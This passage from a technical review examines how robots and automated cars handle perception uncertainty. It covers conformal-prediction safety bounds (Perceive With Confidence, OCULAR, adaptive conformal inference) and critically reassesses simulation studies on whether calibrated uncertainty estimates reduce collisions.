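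A similar correction would work for b(x). Engineers could record complete drives, divide every error by b(x) at that state and keep the largest ratio from each drive. With 19 drives, multiplying b(x) by the largest of the 19 ratios gives a bound that holds throughout a new drive with a probability of at least 95%, if the new drive comes from the same source as the others. But the wider bound would change the planned path, causing a closed-loop distribution shift. Calibrating over a whole region of states avoids this dependence on one path, but according to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires generously sampling several calibration sets from that region.

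Leeman and colleagues name conformal prediction as an alternative to their fitted polynomial. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Glen Chou, with VISION-SLS, has since combined conformal prediction with system level synthesis. The robot plans with a learned model that predicts how its compressed view of the scene will change, and conformal prediction calibrates the error of these predictions.

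## Statistical guarantees for robots in new environments

Leeman and colleagues fitted the error bound of VISION-SLS to images from one car park. A robot sent to customers' offices has to work in rooms its builders have no images of. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit and colleagues, first posted in March 2024) limits how often such a robot collides, provided that the new rooms come from the same source as the calibration rooms. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) extended the paper with faster robot runs and a second type of perception network.

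### A margin around every box

The robot's detector, 3DETR, is a pretrained network that converts depth measurements into boxes around objects. The method keeps the 15 most likely boxes, takes their outlines on the floor and extends each outline by a margin q on all sides. The planner treats everything inside the enlarged outlines as occupied. In the main simulation q was 0.75 metres, so a chair half a metre wide would become an obstacle 2 metres wide.

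To find q, the researchers built 400 simulated rooms in which they knew the position of every chair. Each room gets one score, the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes contain all visible parts of the chairs from every viewpoint. For room i, this is

Uᵢ = the smallest q such that Oᵢ(s) ⊆ Bᵢ(s, q) for all s in S.

Here S is a fixed set of robot states, Oᵢ(s) is the obstacle area visible from state s, and Bᵢ(s, q) is the area covered by the boxes predicted at s after enlargement. If 5 centimetres is enough from every viewpoint but one, which needs 60 centimetres, the room's score is 60 centimetres. The method then applies split conformal prediction to the 400 room scores instead of to errors in individual images.

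### Why calibrating on separate images is not enough

For comparison, the researchers also calibrated a version that limits the error rate averaged over rooms and viewpoints. With the same nominal target of 85%, the margin was only 5 centimetres. That is enough from most viewpoints, but a robot doesn't visit viewpoints at random. Its planner looks for paths through space that the map shows as free, which includes the space occupied by any chair missing from the map. Planned paths can therefore run into detection errors more often than random paths would.

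The robot keeps a spot marked as occupied only if the boxes cover it in every new image of that spot. This quickly trims the oversized outlines, because the robot sees each chair from several sides and keeps only the overlap. But if the boxes fail to cover part of a chair in even one image, the robot permanently removes that part from its map.

Scoring whole rooms avoids both problems. A room passes only if the boxes are adequate from every viewpoint in S, so it doesn't matter which viewpoints the planner chooses.

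Mei and colleagues tested this by changing one planner setting, the weight on the remaining distance to the goal, without changing perception. The table gives percentages of 100 simulated rooms. A misdetection means that the map showed part of an obstacle as free space at some point in the run.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Misdetections | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged over viewpoints | 1 | 54% | 14% |
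| Averaged over viewpoints | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Whole rooms | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Whole rooms | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The paper concludes that a larger shift in viewpoints leads to more misdetections. However, the increase from 54% to 64% could be chance, and collisions decreased. The table better supports the conclusion that, with averaged calibration, a collision rate measured under one planner setting is a poor predictor of the rate under another. An engineer who adjusted the planner after the safety tests would have to repeat them.

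### What the guarantee states

For the main experiments, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 99% over the draw of the calibration rooms, the robot's probability of colliding in a new room is at most 15%.

The calibration rooms and the new room are random, but the robot's route is not. Until something in a room changes, the boxes are either adequate on every visit or inadequate on every visit. The 15% applies to each new room, so a robot with an actual collision rate of 15% would have an 80% chance of at least one collision in ten independent rooms.

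Requiring 99% confidence increases the margin. For 85% coverage on average over calibration sets, the margin would be the 341st-smallest of the 400 scores. To be 99% sure that this particular set gives at least 85% coverage, the method has to use about the 357th. Stricter limits need more rooms. At the same confidence, a 1% limit on collisions needs at least 459 rooms, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 4,603, even if the margin is the largest score.

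The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The calibration rooms and the new room are independent draws from one distribution.
- The obstacles do not move.
- The robot knows its own position and speed, and its planner allows for any uncertainty in its dynamics.
- The planner keeps the robot inside space that the map shows as free and rejects any state from which a collision would be inevitable.

Nobody can check every possible viewpoint, so the researchers used a fixed sample of states as the set S, and the planner used the same sample. The paper gives the sample's size as 400 in one place and 2,000 in another. The proof does not strictly cover images taken between sampled states.

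Sensor noise can count as part of the room, including noise that grows with distance or is similar at neighbouring positions. Noise that changes over time is harder to include. For example, if a patch of sunlight moves across the floor during the day, calibration in the morning would provide no information about the afternoon.

### Hidden chairs and missed chairs

When one chair hides another, calibration excludes the hidden part, because no detector could be expected to report it. The planner handles it instead. Space the robot has not yet seen stays "unknown" on the map, and the robot may not enter it. If the goal lies in unknown space, the robot first drives to the edge of the free space and looks again. It must always be able to stop before the unknown space begins, like a car that passes a blocked view slowly enough to brake. The indoor problem is far easier than the one in Santa Monica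 because the scene is assumed to be static, so hidden objects can't move into the robot's path.

If the detector misses a chair in plain view, there is no box around the chair to enlarge. The room's score is then the margin at which another box grows large enough to cover the chair, for example 3 metres. With 400 calibration rooms, about 43 may have scores above the chosen margin. As long as fewer rooms than that have missed chairs, the margin can stay at 0.75 metres, and the robot may drive into a missed chair. If more rooms had them, the margin would jump to several metres and the robot could hardly move. The method therefore counts missed detections within the permitted 15% and does not correct them.

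### Results in simulated rooms

The simulated rooms measured 8 by 8 metres and contained one to five chairs, and the goal was about 7 metres from the start. In 100 new rooms, the robot with the calibrated boxes had no collisions, reached the goal in 90% and had a misdetection in 7%. Mei and colleagues compared this with a rule of thumb that enlarges boxes more when the detector's confidence is lower. Under that rule, the robot reached the goal more often, in 97% of rooms, but had misdetections in 67% and collisions in 3%.

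Collisions were much rarer than misdetections because a misdetection can cause a collision only if it lies on the robot's path, so the ordinary rooms were a weak test of safety. Across five runs with different targets, averaged calibration avoided collisions in 95 to 99% of rooms, above the required 80 to 95%, and whole-room calibration did so in 99 to 100%. When the researchers placed a single chair directly between the start and the goal, the uncalibrated detector and averaged calibration both exceeded the 15% collision limit, but whole-room calibration stayed within it.

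Engineers can reduce the margin by fine-tuning the detector on rooms like those where the robot will work, but they cannot then use the same rooms for calibration.

| Rooms for fine-tuning | Rooms for calibration | Margin | Reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

None of these versions collided. The margin in the last row is large partly because a small calibration set requires more caution. To keep its 99% confidence with 100 rooms, the method has to use about the 94th-percentile score, compared with about the 89th percentile with 400 rooms.

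Boxes also fit some furniture poorly. When the researchers rotated the chairs at random, the boxes stayed parallel to the walls and the required margin rose to 1.10 metres, which often left no way through. They then tried NU-MCC, a network that estimates the distance from any point to the nearest surface. Every point with an estimated distance of at most q counts as occupied, so the occupied area follows the shape of the chair. Calibration on 300 rooms worked as before. Goal-reaching improved by 46% according to the abstract and 40% according to the results section, with no loss of safety.

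### A quadruped among real chairs

The researchers also tested a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in a real room, where they arranged chairs in 30 different ways. They ran the robot twice in each arrangement, once with whole-room calibration and once with averaged calibration. In a second experiment with 15 new arrangements, they raised the robot's average speed from 0.4 to 1.5 m/s.

| | Whole-room calibration | Averaged calibration |
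| --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions at 0.4 m/s | 3 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Collisions at 1.5 m/s | 3 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Reached the goal at 1.5 m/s | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The difference at the lower speed is too large to be chance, so whole-room calibration made the robot safer. It is less certain whether the robot stayed within the 15% limit. The 95% interval for its collision rate is 2 to 27% at the lower speed and 4 to 48% at the higher speed, where the measured rate was 20%. In four of the higher-speed runs, the robot neither collided nor reached the goal.

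The guarantee does not strictly apply to these runs, because the margin came from simulated rooms with one to five chairs, while the real arrangements had four to eight in the slow runs and six in the fast ones. More chairs mean more opportunities for an error. For example, if each chair independently had the same chance of needing a larger margin, and 15% of rooms with three chairs failed, then 28% of rooms with six chairs would fail. Using depth measurements instead of colour images reduced the difference between simulation and reality, but it did not change the number of chairs.

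At least one of the three slow collisions may have had a cause other than perception. Averaged calibration led to misdetections in every run, and the paper reports that whole-room calibration reduced them by 93.3%. That would leave misdetections in two runs out of 30, too few to explain three collisions. The paper doesn't say what caused the third, but an error in the robot's position estimate or its motion is a plausible cause, since the guarantee assumes that the robot knows its position and that the planner allows for motion errors.

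### Predicting where motion will be uncertain

Even with a perfect map, a robot can slide into an obstacle on a slippery floor. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, use images to predict where slipping is likely. Their method, OCULAR, calibrates the error of the robot's dynamics model, but it assumes that the robot's position and speed are known and that every obstacle in view is correctly identified. *Perceive With Confidence* allows for errors in the detected obstacles, but its planner must be given the uncertainty in the robot's motion.

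OCULAR prepares its bounds in four steps:

1. It combines a depth image with a semantic image, in which every pixel has a class such as road, snow or obstacle, into a small map of the ground ahead. Ground behind an obstacle counts as unknown.
2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduces this map to six numbers.
3. A decision tree uses these numbers, the robot's velocity and its command to sort situations into groups in which the dynamics model makes errors of similar size.
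4. Split conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group, using data that played no part in training the autoencoder or the tree.

The dynamics model predicts the next state as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The error score is the squared distance between the actual state s and the prediction, measured relative to the predicted spread:

(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The state has four components, two for position and two for velocity, so if the model were exactly right, 90% of scores would be below 7.78. If a group's threshold is 31.1 instead, OCULAR multiplies the covariance by 31.1/7.78 = 4, which makes the predicted region twice as wide in every direction. The planner tends to choose commands with small predicted regions, so the robot slows down on ice.

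The method guarantees that, within each group, the region contains the next state with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee covers only one time step, which lasted 0.05 seconds in one set of experiments and 0.2 seconds in the other. To plan further ahead, the method chains several predictions, using images reconstructed from the map. Marques and Berenson call this chaining a heuristic and claim no guarantee for it.

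### Coverage on maps without calibration data

All the experiments were simulations. On slippery ground, the robot's displacement and the effect of its acceleration were 1.3 times as large as on ordinary ground. The dynamics model was correct for ordinary ground but did not account for slippery ground. The calibration data included both, so slippery ground was "unfamiliar" only in the sense that the dynamics model left it out.

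The tests used four flat maps with a simplified sensor and three snowy road maps with simulated cameras. For each test map, OCULAR used calibration data only from the other maps of the same kind. The table shows the range of coverage across maps, against a target of 90%.

| Method | Flat, ordinary | Flat, slippery | Roads, ordinary | Roads, slippery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No calibration | 89.9–90.0% | 6.4% | 90.0% | 56.7% |
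| One threshold for everything | 100% | 61.8–71.6% | 99.1–99.8% | 85.9–93.0% |
| OCULAR without images | 100% | 88.9–90.7% | 96.0–97.4% | 75.6–82.1% |
| OCULAR | 90.5–91.2% | 91.0–93.8% | 90.4–91.5% | 90.1–91.0% |

The version without images can distinguish different speeds but can't distinguish snow from road, so it has to compromise between the two surfaces. On the flat maps, it nearly reached the target on slippery ground, but only by making its regions on ordinary ground about 60 times as large as needed to achieve 90%. On the roads, its regions were too large on ordinary ground and too small on snow. OCULAR's regions on ordinary ground were at most 6% larger than necessary in either setting.

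LUCCa, an earlier method by the same researchers, sets its thresholds by position, so it needs data from the map where the robot will drive. Its coverage was about the same as OCULAR's. A version of OCULAR calibrated only on the tested map also had about the same coverage, which suggests that OCULAR lost little by using other maps.

OCULAR also did best in the planning tests, reaching all its goals without a collision in 30 runs on each of the seven maps. The version without images did so on six maps, usually more slowly, but failed in all 30 runs on one of the roads, where the robot picked up too much speed. With a single threshold for everything, every run failed, because the regions were so large on ordinary ground that every plan appeared to end in a collision, or so small on snow that the robot went too fast.

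These tests favour the method in two ways. First, the slippery ground was equally slippery on every map, as the method assumes, whereas real snow can be powder or ice under the same white surface. Second, OCULAR had between 176,400 and 241,600 calibration steps for the flat maps, but they came from only three maps. *Perceive With Confidence* would count those as three data points, too few for a 90% bound on new maps. Counting each step separately is justified only if steps on the new map behave like steps on the old ones.

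Marques and Berenson report that some settings of the autoencoder and the tree produce poor groups and coverage below the target. They also note that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the ground map, not to predict motion errors. Leeman and colleagues gave this as a reason not to train the compression for VISION-SLS by reconstruction. Reconstruction worked for Marques and Berenson, perhaps because the semantic images had already removed most of the irrelevant detail.

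### When the new place is different

Both guarantees require exchangeability, but neither method detects when it fails. *Perceive With Confidence* adds the same margin in every room. OCULAR's tree assigns every image to one of its groups, even one unlike any in the calibration data.

OCULAR tolerates changes in the proportions of terrain types. Ice has its own threshold, so coverage stays at 90% regardless of how much of a map is icy, as long as the tree separates ice from ordinary ground.

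Reweighting is a more general way to handle such changes, and Angelopoulos and Bates describe it in their introduction to conformal prediction. Each calibration example gets a weight w, which is how much more common its kind is in the new setting than in the calibration data. The margin is then the smallest q for which

(total weight of examples with scores up to q) / (total weight of all examples + weight of the new case) ≥ 1 − α.

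Suppose 80 of 100 calibration rooms are sparsely furnished and 20 are crowded, but half the rooms in the building where the robot will work are crowded. Each crowded calibration room gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each sparse one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If a margin of 0.75 metres is too small in 4 of the sparse rooms and 6 of the crowded ones, the unweighted miss rate is 10%. The weighted rate is (4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5)/100 = 17.5%, and the term for the new room raises it slightly, so the robot needs a wider margin.

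The calculation works only if the builder knows the new proportions and if crowded rooms in the new building are no harder than those in the calibration set. Unequal weights also make the data less informative, so the 100 rooms in this example provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. If the calibration set contains no crowded rooms, reweighting cannot account for them.

Online adjustment doesn't require the builder to know how conditions have changed. In the method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference, the system checks after every step whether the true value was inside the bound and updates the permitted miss rate:

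αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target and γ is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next bound, and a hit raises it by 0.005. For any sequence of data, the miss rate over 1,000 steps will be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%.

This guarantee applies only over the long run, so a robot can still crash in the short run. If fog comes in suddenly, the bound widens only after misses have occurred. Three misses in a row bring αₜ from 0.1 to below zero, and then the bound becomes infinite and no path counts as safe. A robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and updates every half second has travelled more than 2 metres by then. Marques and Berenson also object that the guarantee does not depend on the input, so all the permitted misses could occur in the most dangerous situations.

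The system also has to find out quickly whether it was wrong. This is easy when it predicts where a pedestrian will walk, because it can check a second later, and most uses in robotics are of this kind. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives such adaptive estimates to a robot that learns to move through crowds. The robot succeeded in 96.93% of runs under its training conditions, but that figure doesn't measure how well it adapts to other conditions. A robot whose detector misses a chair may not discover the error until it hits the chair.

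*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* pairs a fixed bound for planning the whole route with an adaptive one for reacting to moving obstacles. It also adjusts the confidence level automatically to keep a feasible path available, so that the robot doesn't get stuck. The confidence level therefore depends partly on how much space there is, and the adjustment may lower it in a narrow corridor full of people, where the robot most needs a reliable bound.

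No adjustment can replace data about a condition that is absent from the calibration data. Suppose all 400 calibration rooms contain wooden furniture and the new room has a glass table. Two detectors could give identical results for wood even though only one of them detects glass. Both would get the same 400 scores, so any calibration method would choose the same margin for both. To be safe with the detector that misses glass, that margin would have to cover a table anywhere in the room, and the robot could not move. Adding 4,000 more rooms with wooden furniture would not help. Adding rooms with glass tables would, but the same problem would remain for other missing objects, such as mirrors or hanging cables.

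A correct guarantee can still be of no use to a particular customer. If one room in 1,000 has a glass table, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 calibration rooms has one. Even if the robot missed every glass table, the collision rate over all rooms would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is well within the 15%. But in an office with a glass table in every meeting room, the robot could fail in all of them.

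The equivalent case for OCULAR is ice that looks like dry road. From the image, OCULAR assigns the robot to the group for ordinary ground, where the calibrated region is almost the same as the uncalibrated one. On the slippery parts of the flat maps, the uncalibrated region contained the robot's next state only 6.4% of the time.

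## Driving simulations that test whether uncertainty estimates improve safety

A calibrated error estimate indicates how wrong perception may be, but calibration doesn't show that a planner will drive more safely with the estimate. Several research groups have compared planners with and without such estimates in simulation. Their results are mixed, partly because few of the comparisons change only the uncertainty estimate.

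### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test runs the same perception system and planner in closed loop under three conditions, with no uncertainty estimate, with the real estimate, and with a distorted one. The testers count collisions in each condition.

The version without an uncertainty estimate also needs a safety margin, because otherwise the test shows only that some margin is better than none. In an invented example, a robot's distance errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in nine scenes out of ten and 50 centimetres in the tenth, where the obstacle is partly hidden. Three planners each use margins that average 42 centimetres. The last column counts only errors in the dangerous direction and assumes that errors are normally distributed.

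| Margin | Clear scenes | Difficult scenes | Errors larger than the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same everywhere | 42 cm | 42 cm | 2.0% |
| Three standard deviations | 30 cm | 150 cm | 0.1% |
| The same margins, shuffled between scenes | 30 or 150 cm | 30 or 150 cm | 2.6% |

The second planner does best because it leaves the widest margins in the scenes with the largest errors. The shuffled version is just as cautious on average, so if it does worse, caution alone can't explain the benefit.

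Scores on recorded drives are a poor substitute for closed-loop tests. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained the driving network DiffusionDrive on several sets of dangerous scenes. After retraining on the set that gave the lowest collision rate on recorded scenes, the network collided in 38.8% of closed-loop runs, compared with 37.5% before retraining.

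Simulations must also report progress alongside collisions, because a car can avoid hitting anything by not moving. In a test of robots among pedestrians, *DUGM-R* (2026) found that the planner with the fewest collisions ran out of time in 61.1% of runs and reached its goal in 35.6%. The occluded-car comparison of VISION-SLS with a certainty-equivalent controller met most of these requirements but did not include a distorted estimate.

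### Two predictors and one planner on nuPlan

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks that predict where other road users will go. Trajectron++ uses their past movements. HAICU has the same basic design but also uses class probabilities from the perception system, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. Both networks describe each possible future by a normal distribution over positions.

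The planner draws an ellipse around each predicted position, adds the dimensions of the two vehicles and keeps the car out of the resulting area. If the uncertainty has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the ellipse is a circle that contains the other vehicle's centre with probability p when its radius is

σ · √(−2 ln(1 − p)).

For p = 0.95, the radius is 2.45σ.

Shah and colleagues ran both versions in closed loop on nuPlan, a driving benchmark in which the other vehicles react to the car. They added a simple baseline that predicts everyone will keep their current velocity, with a fixed standard deviation of 14 centimetres. The table gives results for predictions 8 seconds ahead, with standard errors. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everyone kept their velocity.

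| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress relative to a human driver | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.07 |
| Time to collision (seconds) | 1.19 ± 0.40 | 2.52 ± 0.65 | 1.69 ± 0.75 |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ in the overall score is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over constant velocity is only about one standard error, and with 3-second predictions it shrinks to 0.02 (0.72 against 0.70). The times to collision are too imprecise to distinguish any two methods. Shah and colleagues don't report collisions separately from the overall score, which also rewards progress.

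The reason HAICU did better is harder to determine. Because nuPlan provides no class probabilities, HAICU was tested without the information that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. It had learned from such probabilities on another dataset, so the test compares two trained networks rather than a planner with and without access to perception uncertainty.

Shah and colleagues attribute the result to better calibration, but both networks had a calibration error of 0.13 at 8 seconds. They rely instead on two other measures, the likelihood that each network assigned to what actually happened and the entropy of its predictions. HAICU had the better likelihood, but likelihood depends on accuracy and width as well as calibration. Entropy measures only width, so an overconfident network would also do well on it. The difference in entropy implies that Trajectron++'s ellipses typically had about 6.5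 times the area of HAICU's. Larger ellipses leave less free road, which might explain why the car made so little progress with Trajectron++.

The constant-velocity baseline is also hard to reconcile with their explanation. It scored nearly as well as HAICU, even though a standard deviation of 14 centimetres was far too confident for predictions with an average error of 3.9 metres over 8 seconds. One reason may be that many vehicles in nuPlan keep an almost constant velocity.

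### Stretching and shrinking the ellipses

In the same study, Shah and colleagues also tested distorted uncertainty estimates by multiplying every predicted covariance, which describes the size and shape of the ellipse, by a factor α. This scales the ellipse's width by √α. If the original 95% ellipse was accurate, the scaled ellipse contains the other vehicle only 63% of the time when α is 1/3.

| Factor α | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
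| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAICU, overall score | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| HAICU, progress | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| HAICU, time to collision (seconds) | 2.27 | 2.35 | 3.19 | 1.83 | 2.04 |
| Trajectron++, overall score | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Shrinking HAICU's covariances to a third raised the overall score from 0.73 to 0.77 but reduced the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.35 seconds. Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU's predictions were too cautious and that smaller ellipses increase progress but reduce safety. If so, an engineer who tuned α for the best overall score would get a car with a shorter time to collision.

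However, neither change is larger than its uncertainty. Doubling the covariances also reduced the time to collision, although a more cautious planner should have increased it. The unscaled HAICU scored 0.73 in this test but 0.79 in the main comparison, a larger difference than the gain from shrinking the covariances.

Shrinking Trajectron++'s ellipses to a quarter of their original area (α = 1/4) removed most of the difference in size from HAICU's, but raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.58. Size alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Trajectron++ did worse. Misplaced ellipses are a likelier cause. In one example from Shah and colleagues, HAICU predicted another car's right turn but Trajectron++ didn't.

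The study is good evidence that this planner drives much better with one predictor than with the other at 8 seconds. It is weak evidence that calibration caused the difference, and it doesn't measure how much a planner benefits from receiving perception uncertainty while it drives.

### An agent that knows which cars it can't see

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tests a driving agent with and without information about perceptual uncertainty. In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent controls the accelerator and brake of a car travelling 150 metres along a straight road behind two cars that brake periodically. Its input is a grid of 100 cells showing the road from above. To imitate failures of perception, the researchers deleted the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all three cars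 from the grid.

Grabowsky and colleagues trained three driving agents by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. The agents earned rewards for driving forward quickly and for finishing, and received penalties for colliding, running out of time or not setting off. One agent trained with all cars visible, and the other two trained with some cars deleted from view. Of these two, only the "informed" agent received a signal identifying the missing cars.

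They then tested each agent in 60 runs in which the deletions changed at random.

| | Trained without deletions | Uninformed | Informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished the route | 0 of 60 | 35 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Average distance travelled | 53 m | 133 m | 116 m |
| Average duration (simulation steps) | 552 | 3,818 | 2,516 |
| Average gap to the car ahead | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |

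The uninformed agent became defensive because any stretch of road that looked empty might contain a car. The informed agent could keep its distance when a car ahead was missing and move closer when the signal indicated that it could see everything ahead. In one run, it reduced the gap to between 10 and 15 metres while only the car behind was missing.

The informed agent drove about a third faster on average but less safely, failing in 40 runs compared with 25 for the uninformed agent. Grabowsky and colleagues don't list the causes of these failures, but the published averages and standard deviations imply that at most 6 of the informed agent's failures were timeouts and at most 3 were failures to set off. At least 31 of its 60 runs must therefore have ended in a collision, which is more than the uninformed agent's total failures. Even with every car visible, the informed agent finished only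 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the uninformed agent.

The signal was always correct, arrived without delay and identified the missing cars. No real perception system could provide such a signal, because a detector that could identify the cars it missed would have detected them. At best, a real uncertainty estimate indicates that something may be wrong in part of the image. The experiment therefore represents a best case for the quality of the information.

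An agent can always ignore the signal, so the best possible agent with the signal does at least as well as the best possible agent without it. In the mixed test, the agent with the signal earned 16% less reward than the one without it, so training had not found the best way to use the signal. The study compares only one trained agent of each kind, so another training run might reverse the result. Neither agent had any memory of earlier images, so even the agent with the signal had information only that a car was missing, not where it had last been.

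### How wrong uncertainty misleads a planner

An uncertainty estimate can be too small or too large, and a planner that limits the probability of a collision can respond to an excess in two opposite ways. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian collide if their centres come within 0.8 metres of each other, and the planner rejects any path with a collision probability above 5%. The planner represents the pedestrian's position by a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction. If the robot heads straight for the predicted position, the probability of a collision is

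1 − exp(−0.8² / (2σ²)).

The table compares this with a path that passes 1.5 metres from the predicted position.

| Stated σ | Passing at 1.5 m | Heading straight for the pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 m | 0.7% | 97% |
| 0.5 m | 5.1% | 72% |
| 1 m | 10.5% | 27% |
| 2 m | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| 3 m | 3.1% | 3.5% |

If the true σ is 0.5 metres but the predictor states 0.3, the planner calculates a risk of 0.7% for a path whose true risk is 5.1%, and accepts it. Overconfidence causes crashes in this way because the calculated risk is within the limit, and nothing in the calculation shows that the true risk exceeds it.

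If the predictor outputs 1 metre, the planner rejects both paths and has to find a wider route. A crowded corridor may not have one, so the robot stops even though it could have passed safely. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

At 3 metres, the planner accepts both paths, including the one that leads straight into the pedestrian, because the distribution is now so wide that the probability of finding the pedestrian in any particular spot is small. This effect, called probability dilution, is dangerous because high uncertainty about the pedestrian's position makes the planner rate the path as probably clear. Shah and colleagues' planner avoids this problem because its ellipses always grow as uncertainty increases, so too much uncertainty can only make it more cautious.

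### Predicted risk and actual collisions

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) looked for these effects in a simulated corridor 6 metres wide, where a robot had to travel 36 metres among 6, 12 or 18 pedestrians. Twenty times a second, the planner sampled 400 command sequences and estimated the collision probability of each from uncertainty about the robot's own position and the pedestrians' future positions. The researchers made each uncertainty estimate overconfident or underconfident and compared the predicted risk for the next time step with what happened.

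The table shows the four combinations with 18 pedestrians. A time step counts as a collision if the robot's centre is within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian's centre.

| Pedestrian prediction | Robot's own position | Predicted risk | Steps in collision | Reached the goal | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.8% | 87.7% | 47 s |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47.3% | 47 s |
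| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95.4% | 57 s |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67.3% | 47 s |

With both sources overconfident, collisions were more than 50 times as frequent as predicted. Serfling and colleagues also computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none). The planner scored 0.0472. A planner that always predicted no collision would have scored about 0.0482, so these risk estimates were almost useless. Even the most pessimistic combination predicted less than half of the actual collisions, so an underconfident estimate of positions can still produce an overconfident estimate of risk.

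The third row is the study's example of freezing, though the robot slowed down rather than stopped and reached its goal more often than with any other combination. It also spent the smallest share of its time in collision, but its trips took longer. Multiplying that share by the trip duration gives about 2.3 seconds in collision per trip, the same as in the first row, so the extra caution did not clearly reduce contact with pedestrians.

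Serfling and colleagues cite the last two rows as evidence of probability dilution. When the estimate of the robot's own position also became underconfident, predicted risk fell by half, the robot sped up and success dropped from 95.4% to 67.3%. This fits their explanation, but the robot may also have failed to reach its goal because its position estimate was less accurate. The researchers made the estimate underconfident by increasing the motion noise assumed by the localisation software, which can worsen the estimated position as well as increase its stated uncertainty. Success also fell sharply when they made the same change with overconfident pedestrian predictions.

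The limit on risk is also unclear, because one formula in the paper sets it at 5% and another at 95%. A 95% limit would rule out almost no paths, so dilution would have to act mainly through a separate penalty on risky paths.

The study doesn't test whether correct calibration would have helped. With the default settings, the robot reached its goal in 78.0% of runs with 18 pedestrians, less often than with two of the four distorted combinations. Serfling and colleagues describe the default settings as untuned and did not score the risk predictions they produced, so these settings can't serve as a well-calibrated baseline.

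### Better calibration with the same planner

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, came closer to such a comparison. They trained each of four network designs for predicting pedestrians' paths in two ways, with the usual objective and with one that rewards calibration, and kept the planner the same. With four sets of recorded pedestrian movements, this gave 16 pairs to compare.

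Calibration improved in 15 of the 16 pairs. Collisions fell in 10 pairs, rose in 5 and stayed the same in one, and the average collision rate fell from 15.3% to 12.6%. A split of 10 to 5 could easily be due to chance. The results were most consistent in the densest crowd, where collisions fell for all four designs. One design's collision rate there fell from 29% to 15% with almost no change in travel time. In the recordings outside a hotel, calibration improved for all four designs, but collisions rose for three.

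The robot also took longer in 13 of the 16 pairs. In one pair, collisions fell from 20% to 9% but travel time doubled, so a larger fixed margin might have worked as well. The new objective also changes the predicted positions, and the researchers tuned its settings for each design but left the original settings unchanged. The recorded pedestrians could not step aside for the robot, which probably makes collisions more frequent than in a real crowd.

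The planner is only partly protected against probability dilution. It estimates the collision probability as the predicted density at the robot's position times the area in which the two would touch, and rejects positions where this estimate exceeds 20%. With the sizes used in the simulations, the estimate can never exceed 0.08/σ², so the limit rules out no positions when σ is above about 0.63 metres. A second rule keeps the robot at least 0.8 metres from the predicted position, whatever the stated uncertainty.

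Studies that remove uncertainty from a planner often find the same trade-off between speed and safety. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) reports that cars that used predictions of others' intentions but ignored the uncertainty of those predictions drove faster and arrived safely less often. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), using a single overall measure of the perception model's reliability greatly reduced collisions but caused many timeouts. Using a map of which parts of the image were unreliable made the vehicle much more efficient, presumably because it could avoid the areas shown in those parts without slowing down everywhere.

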